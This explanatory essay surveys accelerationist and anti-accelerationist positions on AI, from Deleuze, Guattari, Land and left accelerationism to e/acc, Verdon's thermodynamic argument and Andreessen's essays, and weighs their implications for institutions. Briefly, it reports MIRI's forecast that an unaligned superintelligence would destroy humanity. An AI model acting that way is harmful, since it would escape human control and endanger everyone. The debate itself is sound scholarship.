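# Accelerationist and Anti-Accelerationist Positions on AI and Their Consequences for Institutions

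## What accelerationists and their critics disagree about

Accelerationism is the view that people should intensify technological and market change rather than restrain it. In the dispute over artificial intelligence (AI), accelerationists want companies to develop the technology faster and everyone else to adopt it sooner. Philosophers and cultural theorists used the word before this dispute began. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes their idea as the view that capitalism, technology and modernity have created problems that we can escape only by going "through" them.

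Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its adherents want AI to advance as fast as possible under little or no regulation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, a hostile account, attributes to them the beliefs that everything good comes from growth, that free markets organise a technological society best, and that intelligence and energy use should feed each other without limit. (Far-right "militant accelerationists", who hope to hasten social collapse through violence, share the word and belong to a different subject.)

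"Anti-accelerationist" here means anyone who opposes speeding up AI. Few people call themselves this, and those it covers have different reasons. Safety advocates want to slow or control AI because advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects (an existential risk). Labour critics judge AI by its effects on jobs, wages and workers' say over their work. Critical scholars stress AI's present harms, such as surveillance and racial bias, and the power it gives its owners.

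An institution is a lasting organisation or set of rules through which people decide and act together, such as a court, an agency, a union, a university or a market. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, sociologists apply the term to governments, hospitals and business corporations, but also to families and languages. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that civic institutions are strong because they can adapt while people still accept their authority. If that is right, the pace of technological change matters separately from the technology's merits, because people need time to revise rules and roles.

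The dispute involves institutions in two ways. Somebody has to govern AI, and the candidates include legislatures, regulators, courts, the developers themselves and customers in a market. Institutions also have to decide where to use AI in their own work, such as whether a university lets it grade essays or an army lets it pick targets. These two questions can be answered separately, so a government could leave developers almost unregulated and still keep AI out of its benefits offices.

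### Three claims that people run together

Accelerationists and their critics often confuse three questions. The first is whether anyone can slow AI, given the competition between firms and between states. The second is whether the benefits of getting AI sooner outweigh the harms. The third is who should decide how fast to go, which would remain open even if everyone knew the ideal speed.

Taking a side in one of these disagreements doesn't settle the others. Someone can think a slowdown is impossible and regret that, or want AI sooner and insist that an elected parliament set the terms. Even if AI is coming anyway, it doesn't follow that we should welcome it, though people often argue this way. Its inevitability would show only that resisting its development is pointless. A town could still decide whether its police may use the resulting systems.

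Suppose a company offers a hospital a model that reads chest scans for signs of cancer. The head of radiology and a nurse who represents the staff union have both read the trial results, and they agree on speed. Both want the hospital to start using the model this year because it finds tumours that tired doctors miss. But the radiologist thinks senior doctors should decide when staff may overrule the model, while the nurse wants the staff to vote on the rules and have the power to switch it off. They may also agree on what is feasible, since the hospital can refuse this product but can do nothing to slow the company's work on the next one.

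The disagreement over whether faster AI development is better seems to be more about predictions than values, at least among guests on one podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) examines what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI's risks from 2018 to 2026. The researchers had language models break each guest's reasoning into premises, then pair optimists with pessimists and find the premises they disagreed on. They set aside any disagreement that would disappear once the pair resolved another one, and called the rest "roots". On existential risk, 40% of the roots were causal claims, 26% were forecasts, 19% were claims about current facts and 11% were values. On jobs, 48% were forecasts and 7% were values.

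The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task, to emerge gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up. Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could leave no second chance. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate many jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will spread without deliberate policy. They also disagree about what society owes people who lose from a change that is good on average, which is a value judgement that more evidence won't settle.

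Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 chains of reasoning that the models extracted, so the data look sound. However, the sample is narrower than the subject because it consists of prominent people on a show that leans towards science and technology. The researchers also sorted opinions by attitude to risk, but an optimist about risk need not be an accelerationist, and the results provide little information about who should decide.

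### Three texts and what they imply for governance

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) gives authority a more central place. It compares three groups by reading one manifesto-like text from each. For those who warn of existential risk, it uses *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which predicts that superintelligence will destroy humanity if it arrives without alignment, a way to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For accelerationists, it uses an individual's text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, because formal accelerationist organisations are less common. For critical scholars, it uses the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which does its research together with marginalised communities.

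Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions about each text, covering four dimensions, and then identified what each implied for governance. The table summarizes their interpretation.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vision of the future** | Survival comes first; without it nothing else matters | Abundance through endless growth | Repair of present injustice, with communities shaping technology |
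| **Social order and values** | Safety, which AI labs do not take seriously enough | Markets, ambition and risk-taking; regulators and sceptics stand in the way | Solidarity, shared authorship, fair pay for people who take part in research |
| **Science and technology** | Capable of great progress and of destroying its makers | The source of material and moral progress | Political tools; sometimes the right choice is not to build |
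| **Human agency** | A narrow window in which governments can still act together | Entrepreneurs drive progress; collective control obstructs it | Organised communities can change a course that otherwise deepens inequality |
| **Implied governance** | International control, with an "off switch" for superintelligence | As little regulation as possible | Accountability to affected communities, including their right to refuse |

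The bottom row covers who governs AI. The texts' coverage of where institutions should use it is less even. MIRI's warning is about superintelligence and gives a hospital no particular reason to reject a cancer-scanning model. Andreessen's argument favours buying it. Only the DAIR text offers a general reason to refuse a system that works as its makers intended, which is that the people it affects don't want it.

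Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are "deterministic", meaning that each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That term is too strong, because a warning that disaster will follow unless governments act assumes that governments can act. MIRI and, for the same reason, DAIR therefore think that people can change AI's course. The comparison does show that each text ties its forecast to one kind of actor it treats as legitimate (governments acting together for MIRI, entrepreneurs for Andreessen, affected communities for DAIR). A reader who accepts the forecast can then accept the claim about authority without examining it.

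Oldenburg and Papyshev propose what they call pragmatic governance. Officials would record the harms and benefits that AI systems actually produce, test policies in small pilots, revise them as results come in, and give injured people a working way to seek redress. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge the objection that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. They answer that nuclear regulators plan for unlikely disasters and also learn from accidents, but they leave open whether the comparison holds for AI. But LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people could recover from AI's failures. A method that learns from failures suits the hospital's diagnostic model, whose errors doctors can count and correct, far better than it suits a system whose first grave failure might leave no chance to correct it.

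One text per group is thin evidence about the groups. Andreessen is a single investor. DAIR's document explains how to do research, not what to legislate, so much of what it implies for governance comes from its interpreters. MIRI does not represent safety advocates at large well. *Whose Safety?* (2026), itself a critical work, describes the safety movement as a community of researchers in alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance, and credits its thinking about catastrophe with shaping the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish. Helping a developer write such a framework helps it continue its work, which is hard to reconcile with support for an off switch. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. They also find similar assumptions in the policies of several governments, but they did not trace where those assumptions came from, so the similarity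 does not prove that any of the three groups influenced a law.

### The missing labour group

The study has no labour group and includes no union's own views. Exploitation of workers appears in it as one concern of the critical scholars. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, a public discussion at Harvard in November 2025, also had no union speaker. Its organisers divided the field into accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics, and invited one speaker for each.

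On 15 October 2025, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, launched its "Workers First Initiative on AI", a set of principles for employers and legislators (Axios, *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush*, 2025). In its announcement, the federation did not call for a halt to AI. Its president, Liz Shuler, rejected the idea that the United States must choose between competitiveness and workers' rights, calling it a "false choice". Chrissy Lynch, who heads the federation's Massachusetts branch, described one possible future in which AI makes work easier and safer, and another in which algorithms set production quotas.

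Labour critics can share some of the accelerationists' hopes for productivity and still fight them over who gets to decide. Shuler was blunter about this in 2026, when the AFL-CIO published its own poll and she said that workers trusted the labour movement on AI more than either political party, their employers or the technology companies. The AFL-CIO has a stake in that finding, but her claim still shows that the unions want a share in the decision.

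### Why "accelerationist versus doomer" misdescribes the field

Adherents of e/acc often call their opponents "doomers", and people now often describe the whole dispute as e/acc against doomers. That description fits the argument between Andreessen and MIRI, but it leaves out a union negotiating over algorithmic quotas, or a scholar who thinks talk of extinction is part of the industry's hype.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) criticises a different division, "ethics" against "alignment", which roughly matches critical scholars against safety advocates. Its reasoning also applies to accelerationists and their critics. The paper lists questions on which a person's answer to one need not predict their answer to another: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, whether the concentration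 of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and how far anyone can steer the technology. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The paper also names groups outside both camps, including e/acc, the open-source community, security professionals and d/acc, the programmer Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Bristow and colleagues worry that a false picture of the debate can become true as people sort themselves into the camps they read about.

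Accelerationism's opponents are not a single camp. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues recall that other researchers working on AI's risks to society objected strongly that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harms already under way. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. Just 5% of the papers supplied over 85% of the links between the fields. The split is less clean than these figures suggest, because the sorting relied on keywords, and about half of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both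 fields. Still, the hostility continues. In November 2026 *Whose Safety?* repeated the charge that the safety movement has intellectual roots in eugenics.

Alliances also cross the supposed front line. Fortune (2023) counted "at least three extremes" in the debate and noted that Andreessen feared regulation would produce a cartel of government-approved AI vendors. Critics of Big Tech share that fear of entrenched companies. Andreessen concluded that everyone should build as fast as possible, which is close to the opposite of what they want. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, points to an AI bill that put the right-wing populist Steve Bannon on the same side as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. (Justen discloses that his employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, itself a major player among the factions he describes.)

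*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Those in the "tool" cluster were also less familiar with safety research. This is some evidence that views on what advanced AI will be like divide roughly into two sides. The clusters are a poor guide to views on policy, however, because an accelerationist and a union official can both regard AI as a tool and disagree completely about who should control it.

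A letter to Congress from the spring of 2026 shows how agreement on authority can bring together people who disagree on other things. The signatories of the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) include the AFL-CIO and several large unions; Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects; and the Future of Life Institute, which signed after the letter had gone to Congress. They ask for minimum federal protections for workers that states would be free to exceed. They do not ask for a pause, and they did not have to take a view on human extinction to sign.

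## Before 2022: accelerationism as a theory of capitalism

Accelerationism began as an argument about how capitalism might end. In *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), the cultural theorist Benjamin Noys named the tendency in order to attack it. He applied the name to a few French writers of the 1970s, including the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Later accelerationists split into a right and a left that wanted nearly opposite institutions.

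### Deleuze and Guattari's question

Deleuze and Guattari wrote *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) in the aftermath of the French protests of May 1968. In its most quoted passage, they ask whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do. They suggest that it may be better to go further into the market's own movement and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credit to Friedrich Nietzsche.

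Deleuze and Guattari call that movement "deterritorialization", in which people, things or activities come loose from the place, custom or authority that used to fix what they were for. Suppose custom binds a family to a lord's field. Once the lord can sell the field and hire whomever he likes, the family loses its place and its protection, but it can also leave. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism loosened such ties more thoroughly than any earlier society, but also kept binding people again, for example to the family or the nation. Going further would mean loosening these ties faster than capitalism could retie them.

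The suggestion in *Anti-Oedipus* was tentative, and *Escape Velocities* (Williams 2013) notes that Deleuze and Guattari ended up advising caution. Karl Marx had made a similar argument in an 1848 speech, quoted in Nick Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). Marx said he favoured free trade because it pushed the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme and so hastened revolution. He identified who would end capitalism and what would drive them to it, whereas the passage in *Anti-Oedipus* identifies no one who would do so.

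### Land's runaway process

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed French theory with science fiction and dance music. He answered Deleuze and Guattari's question with an unqualified yes. In *Meltdown* (1994), he imagines markets that learn to manufacture intelligence while governments struggle to regain control, and he writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

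Land's prose is lurid, but his model is fairly simple. A thermostat works by negative feedback. It cuts the heating when a room gets too warm, which keeps the temperature steady. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. Land thinks capitalism works like this, with commerce and industry each stimulating the other. In *Teleoplexy*, an essay that Urbanomic published in 2014, he says capital accumulates when people divert resources from immediate consumption into better productive equipment, which then yields a larger surplus to divert. Since each round is both an investment and a technical improvement, Land treats economics and technology as one process.

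Machine intelligence is part of that process from the start. Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, reports Land's long-held belief that "capitalism is AI". The idea makes more sense if you think of a market as a way of processing information, in which prices combine what millions of people know and direct resources with nobody in charge. AI would then be the same process running on new hardware. Land calls humanity the "temporary host" of this process, which depends less on people as machines take over judgement as well as physical work.

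Part of this is plainly right, since firms do reinvest profits in machines that earn more profits. But even if nobody steers the whole economy, it doesn't follow that nobody can steer any of it. Governments tax, ban and subsidise things all the time. Land dismisses such measures as mere delays and inhibitions. How strong they are is a factual question, though, and he doesn't try to measure it. He also gives people no reason to welcome the outcome, because on his account growth has no purpose except more growth. (Effective accelerationists, who borrow from him, had to supply a reason of their own.)

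Land's point about time has held up better. He argues that faster change leaves less time for decisions, until institutions are so rushed that every response comes too late. Hartzog and Silbey's argument that civic institutions depend on being able to adapt implies the same danger. Land expects paralysis and regards it as part of the process. Someone who values courts or parliaments could accept his description and conclude that the process should slow down.

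### The left version

In May 2013 Williams and the political theorist Nick Srnicek published their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They wanted to keep Land's enthusiasm for technology but discard his faith in capitalism. They argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back. Companies fought over patents and sold slightly better gadgets, while the three-hour working day that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 had never arrived. In their view, the left had no answer because it was too attached to protest marches and small local projects. They wanted it to take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and put them to common use.

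The manifesto's argument depends on a distinction between speed and acceleration. Speed means moving faster under the same rules, as when a company releases a marginally better phone every year. Williams and Srnicek think Land's capitalism can do only this. Acceleration includes the ability to choose a new direction, so a society that used rising productivity to halve everyone's working hours would count as accelerating.

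In *Escape Velocities*, Williams rejects Land's position, among other reasons, because capitalism had not dissolved the old order as Land predicted. Thatcher and Reagan, for example, combined deregulation with an appeal to traditional family values. Williams also argues that innovation had stalled. That claim looks weak now, since within ten years private companies had built the large language models at the centre of the present debate. The manifesto was more accurate in predicting that automation would spread through intellectual work.

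Williams also borrows an argument from the philosopher Reza Negarestani that Land's runaway process can't reach the climax he foresees because it depends on computation. Computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements, whereas nature is continuous, and in a complex system a tiny rounding error can grow very large. This objection is weak. Rounding limits how far ahead a computer can forecast the weather, but a program can outperform its predecessor without modeling nature perfectly.

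Williams's deeper disagreement with Land is about freedom. Land wants capital to be free from human interference, while Williams wants people to be able to carry out what they decide together. He thinks this kind of freedom takes rules, knowledge and collective control.

Srnicek and Williams turned these ideas into a programme in *Inventing the Future* (2015), which largely avoids the word "accelerationism". They call for full automation, a shorter working week with no loss of pay, and a basic income high enough to live on, paid to everyone on top of existing public services. They also want people to stop treating paid work as the measure of a person's worth. The basic income would encourage automation, because people could turn down bad jobs, and employers who had to pay more to fill them would have a reason to automate. Srnicek and Williams also want democratic control over which technologies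 society develops, partly because governments paid for much of the risky early research behind them.

### Company-states and public planning

Land's later writing also describes institutions. *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) sets out a proposal by the blogger Curtis Yarvin (writing as Mencius Moldbug) to treat a state as a business that owns a country. Those who really hold power would receive tradable shares in it. Shareholders would elect a board, which would appoint managers to run the country for profit. Residents would be customers with no say in politics, but they could move elsewhere. Land summarizes this as "No voice, free exit." *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit* (Smith and Burrows, 2021) describes the broader vision as a splintering of nation-states into such "gov-corps".

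Yarvin argues that elected politicians hold power briefly, so they gain by spending whatever their opponents would otherwise inherit. Someone who owned the country, he says, would protect its long-term value and would have to treat residents well or lose them to a competitor. His closest examples of such a state are the Prussia of Frederick the Great and, more recently, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai.

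However, leaving is a poor substitute for voting. People who leave can lose their homes, jobs and daily contact with relatives, and another state has to let them in. A company-state would have the least reason to please the residents who would find it hardest to leave. No one could guarantee the right to leave, either. Land endorses Yarvin's view that a constitution has only as much authority as the sovereign allows it, and the same would apply to a promise of free exit.

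Williams and Srnicek want a public authority strong enough to plan an economy. Their model is Cybersyn, which the British management theorist Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. According to Williams, it included an economic simulator, software that checked factory performance, an operations room, and a national network of telex machines linked to one mainframe computer. In their manifesto, Williams and Srnicek concede that the project failed and attribute the failure to the political and technical limits of its time. A military coup ended Allende's government in 1973, so Cybersyn provides little evidence about whether such planning would work over decades.

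The 2015 programme would need a state that can raise enough tax to fund a basic income, and either laws or union agreements to shorten the working week. Yet the manifesto calls organised labour "sclerotic" and capable at best of limiting harm. Williams and Srnicek knew they were relying on weak unions, and one of their goals was to rebuild workers' power by uniting people in scattered, insecure jobs.

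The manifesto is less convincing on democracy. It defines democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", and says that voting and discussion are not enough to define it. It also says that secrecy and exclusion have a place in effective politics. But people need some procedure for removing planners who serve them badly. Without one, a planning authority could call itself democratic whatever the public thought of it.

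If a port could replace its crane drivers with automated cranes, both Yarvin's managers and Srnicek and Williams's planners would do so, but the two sides disagree about who should decide and who should gain. Yarvin's managers would automate to raise the value of the shares, and drivers who objected could look for work in another country. Under Srnicek and Williams's left programme, the drivers would have a basic income, the remaining work would be spread over shorter weeks, and the drivers' union would bargain over the terms, as unions now seek to do over AI.

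### Noys's objection and what became of the movement

In the passage that Williams quotes, Noys says that the accelerationists he describes start from Marx's remark that capital is itself the real barrier to capitalist production. They conclude that we must crash through the barrier by radicalising capitalism, a strategy Noys sums up as "the worse the better". He objects that intensifying capitalism gives no means of leaving it. In *Days of Phuture Past*, he argues that capitalism can speed up and still repeat itself, so someone has to interrupt it, and he uses the critic Walter Benjamin's image of revolution as pulling the emergency brake on a train.

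Williams and Srnicek inadvertently support him in the manifesto. They say that the free-market policies dominant since 1979 systematically weakened organised labour. If so, intensifying capitalism damaged the group that Marx expected to end it.

Left accelerationists can reply that the objection refutes Land but not them, because they never thought speed would be enough. They say that technology will not save anyone without political action, and they want more technology because it helps to win political conflicts. This answers Noys, but if political organisation provides the way out of capitalism, it is hard to see what acceleration adds to the older socialist idea that workers should take control of the means of production.

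Land made much the same criticism from the right in 2017, when he wrote that left accelerationism had turned back into traditional socialism. He thinks this was bound to happen because anything that keeps accelerating society is capital. That makes his claim true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. If a public research programme sped up technology, he could call the programme capital. Negarestani complains about this kind of reasoning in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), describing a position that "immunizes itself against reasons".

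In November 2025 Noys returned to the subject in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, the preface to a new edition of his book *Malign Velocities*. He finds few remaining accelerationists, especially on the left, where the movement has taken "more sober and restrained forms". He grants that accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of technology, but thinks they mostly replaced it with an equally uncritical love of technology. He argues that the surviving form is right accelerationism, in which he includes effective accelerationism.

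Noys also discusses the far-right militants who use the term "accelerationism". They attack places where races mix or minorities worship, to provoke racial conflict rather than to speed up technology.

Noys, a long-standing opponent of accelerationism, worries mainly that talk of merging with machines distracts people from asking who controls the machines. Srnicek and Williams did ask that question, but their answer depended on institutions they knew were weak. The survival of the right-wing version doesn't show that its arguments were better, because investors and technology companies had money to put behind ideas that suited them, whereas the left-wing programme needed governments and unions to act.

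## 2022–2023: effective accelerationism and techno-optimism

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, posted "Introducing effective accelerationism". He described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several users replied by asking what it was. The name, shortened to e/acc, combines accelerationism with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts existential risk from AI among its main causes. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

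In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), Verdon gave people a reason to welcome acceleration, which Land had not done. He argued from a theory about energy and matter that technology should be left to the market.

### The argument of the notes

Verdon wrote the notes quickly, as a loose series of points. Put in order, his argument is:

1. Physics favours matter that captures useful energy from its surroundings and turns it into entropy, which is roughly energy dispersed as useless heat. The mechanism is "dissipative adaptation", a theory of the physicist Jeremy England.
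2. Life, evolution and intelligence all come from this tendency, because things that replicate and think capture more energy.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms of the same kind. Capitalism moves resources to those most useful to civilisation, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
4. A population adapts faster the more its members differ in fitness (Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection). Civilisation therefore needs variety and competition.
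5. Central control of anything so complex fails, because officials have crude models and incomplete information. It also suppresses the variety that adaptation needs.
6. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.
7. Governments should therefore leave new technologies, including AI, to the market.

The use of physics makes this argument unusual. *Effective Accelerationism* (XG, 2023), a short post by a writer on the older accelerationism, dismisses e/acc as a "rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism", which would be fair if the physics added nothing to the argument.

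### What England's physics shows

England studies matter that keeps receiving energy from outside, such as chemicals under sunlight. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014), the paper Verdon relies on, begins with a result about processes running backwards. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, friction turns its motion into heat in the cloth. For the shot to reverse itself, the atoms of the cloth would have to push the ball back all at once, which is possible but extremely unlikely. The physicist Gavin Crooks quantified this in 1999. If a process adds an amount ΔS of entropy to its surroundings, its exact reversal is less likely by a factor of e^ΔS.

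Perunov and colleagues use this to compare two outcomes, A and B, that a system might reach from the same starting point in the same time:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \Delta\ln R + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

Each Δ on the right is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as that outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. R is the chance of going back to the start. It is higher for outcomes with low barriers in the way, and these are also easier to reach. Ψ is the average heat the system gives off on the way, divided by the temperature. Φ grows as that heat becomes more erratic.

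If the other terms are equal, a system is more likely to end up in the state it reaches by absorbing more energy and reliably releasing it as heat. In the paper's simplest example, a particle sits in the middle of three sites, with equal barriers on either side. When an outside force rapidly raises and lowers the left-hand site and its barrier, the particle becomes more likely to hop left, giving off heat as it does. But Perunov and colleagues had to choose the force so that the chance of hopping back was the same from both sides. In most real systems the other terms differ too, and they can outweigh the effect of the heat.

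Verdon's first premise includes Ψ but leaves out the other terms. Perunov and colleagues warn that maximising Ψ alone "is not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome", and they point out that a driven system can produce much of its heat in cycles that cause no net change. They also stress that their argument does not refer to self-replication, whereas Verdon uses that argument to explain why life replicates.

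*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) identifies another gap. A path that absorbs energy is more likely than its reverse, but it need not be more likely than a different path from the same start. At equilibrium, arrangements of matter with less energy are more likely, but physicists have no similarly simple rule for driven matter. *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states* (Calvert and Randall, 2023) reports that no property plays the role of energy for all systems away from equilibrium, although one called "rattling" predicts how a broad class of them behaves.

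England was more careful than his admirers, calling the mechanism "hypothesized" in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015). A reader commenting on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes another caveat from the paper, that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A glass that resonates with a singer's note absorbs a lot of energy from it until it shatters, after which it absorbs very little.

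The LessWrong essay tests England's theory at the large scale on which e/acc's claims depend. England's equation applies to a system that an outside force does work on. The Earth qualifies because it receives sunlight, but as far as anyone knows nothing outside the universe does work on it, so the equation does not support claims about where the universe is heading. The equation also predicts little about planets. Mercury receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth but has no life. A commenter objects that the essay looks only at large systems, and that in some smaller ones the balance may favour complex structures. This is a reasonable defence of England's theory, but it does not support Verdon's attempt to derive a rule for civilisations.

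If more entropy were the goal, life would also be a strange way to pursue it. Black holes hold vastly more entropy than stars, gas and living things together. The essay describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and then prevents two small black holes from merging in order to protect an inhabited system. Stopping the merger would avert more entropy than the civilisation could produce in billions of years. Verdon would presumably applaud that civilisation, which suggests that he values what people do with energy rather than the entropy they create.

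### Whether a tendency is a reason

Even if the universe did favour energy-hungry civilisations, that alone would not be a reason to build one. A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is to recycle her nutrients. The doctor could be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that would not justify letting her die.

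If acceleration is a natural tendency, like gravity, it is also hard to explain why it needs a movement to promote it. If people can slow it down, they need a reason other than its being natural not to do so.

Defenders of e/acc sometimes answer that values evolve, so the values that survive will be those that make their holders grow. At most, this argument predicts which values will be common. If a conquering empire wiped out every peaceful neighbour, its values would survive, but that would not make the conquest right.

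Verdon also hints at a better version of the argument. He warns that a civilisation that tries to stand still is heading for "catastrophic failure". If he is right, someone who wants humanity to last has a practical reason to keep it growing and adapting. But this version depends on ordinary evidence about which policies help a society survive, and England's equation provides none. A society could grow quickly for a century and still be wise to delay one dangerous technology.

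### Markets, variance and central control

Verdon's claim that capitalism is a form of intelligence is partly right, because prices combine information that no single person has, as Land also thought. But a market responds to what people can pay for. If malaria patients are poor and advertisers are rich, a market that is working normally may direct more chips and engineers to advertising than to a malaria vaccine. Verdon uses "utility" to mean both usable energy and what benefits civilisation, and his argument works only if they are the same.

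Verdon then brings in a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In Verdon's version, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fisher's original counts only heritable variance, and it covers only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes, leaving out the effects of changes in the environment.

Suppose, for example, that half the bacteria in a flask grow by 1% an hour and half by 3%, and each passes its rate on to its offspring. The average growth rate is 2% and the variance is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, so the average at first rises by 0.01 percentage points an hour. If every bacterium grew by 2%, selection could not change the average. As the faster strain becomes more common and replaces the slower one, the variance shrinks and the average stops rising.

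Fitness here means leaving more copies. The nearest equivalent for a company is growing faster than its rivals or being imitated by them. A cigarette company can be very fit in this sense. Even if the theorem carries over to markets, it predicts only that companies will be good at growing, which may not benefit anyone else. It also weakens Verdon's argument in one respect, because selection reduces variety, so markets stay varied only if new companies can keep entering.

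Verdon's case against central control is stronger. Officials who try to run an economy must simplify it, the information they receive gets worse as it passes up the hierarchy, and a corrupt person at the top can do enormous damage. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about knowledge, and the record of central planning supports him.

Most regulation, however, is not central planning. An agency can require crash tests without predicting where anyone will drive. A government could ban lead in petrol on good evidence that lead harms children, without modelling the whole economy. Verdon's reasoning is a strong argument against an office that decides what every AI company builds, but a much weaker one against requiring a company to test its model for a particular danger before selling it.

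Verdon's claim that society is too chaotic for anyone to predict what a regulation will do also undermines his confidence that acceleration will end well, since no one could predict that either. He partly admits this when he writes that e/acc is about "having faith" in the process of adaptation.

The same objections apply to a few dominant AI companies, because a company is run as a hierarchy even in a competitive market. If three companies supplied the models that most schools, banks and newspapers use, their executives would decide how those models answer millions of people, with limited knowledge of those people. One bad decision or corrupt executive could do harm in many institutions at once. The variety Verdon wants would also disappear.

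He could reply that a company that governs its customers badly will lose them, while a ministry will not. This is a good answer where customers can leave and rivals can enter. It is weaker for the most capable models, which take more money and chips to train than most newcomers can obtain, and weaker still if a hospital has built all its records around one supplier. An e/acc supporter who takes the argument about control seriously should want the state to keep the market open, for example through competition law.

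### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen gave these ideas money and a large audience. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World* in response to what he called a "hysterical freakout" in Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. In October he published the manifesto that Oldenburg and Papyshev later used to represent accelerationists. Both essays argue mostly from economics and don't invoke thermodynamics.

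In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth". He counts three sources of growth (population, natural resources and technology) and thinks only technology can keep producing it forever. He argues that new tools let people produce more with less, which lowers prices. Customers then have money left to spend on other things, and companies hire people to make them. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, with the rest going to society.

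This is a serious argument, and growth has lifted enormous numbers of people out of poverty. But Andreessen also quotes the economist Paul Collier, who says that growth is "not a cure-all", which contradicts the claim that everything good follows from growth. Collier's view is more defensible, and it leaves a lot for institutions to do. Andreessen says that markets create the wealth that pays for welfare programmes and basic research, but somebody still has to tax that wealth and decide to spend it that way. Nordhaus's figure is an average for past inventions, so we can learn little from it about a technology whose harms might fall on people who neither make nor buy it.

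In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that fears of mass unemployment wrongly assume a fixed amount of work. If AI took every existing job, he says, prices would fall to almost nothing and entrepreneurs would create new industries. In the manifesto he adds that the principle of comparative advantage guarantees high employment, since even someone who is best at everything gains by buying from others. The principle shows that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't prevent wages from falling. If a machine can do a job for a dollar an hour, few employers will pay a person much more to do the same work.

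His moral argument in the manifesto is that slowing AI "will cost lives", and that a death AI could have prevented "is a form of murder". The first claim deserves more attention than critics usually give it. When a regulator takes an extra year to approve a good drug, few accounts of the decision mention the people who died waiting for it.

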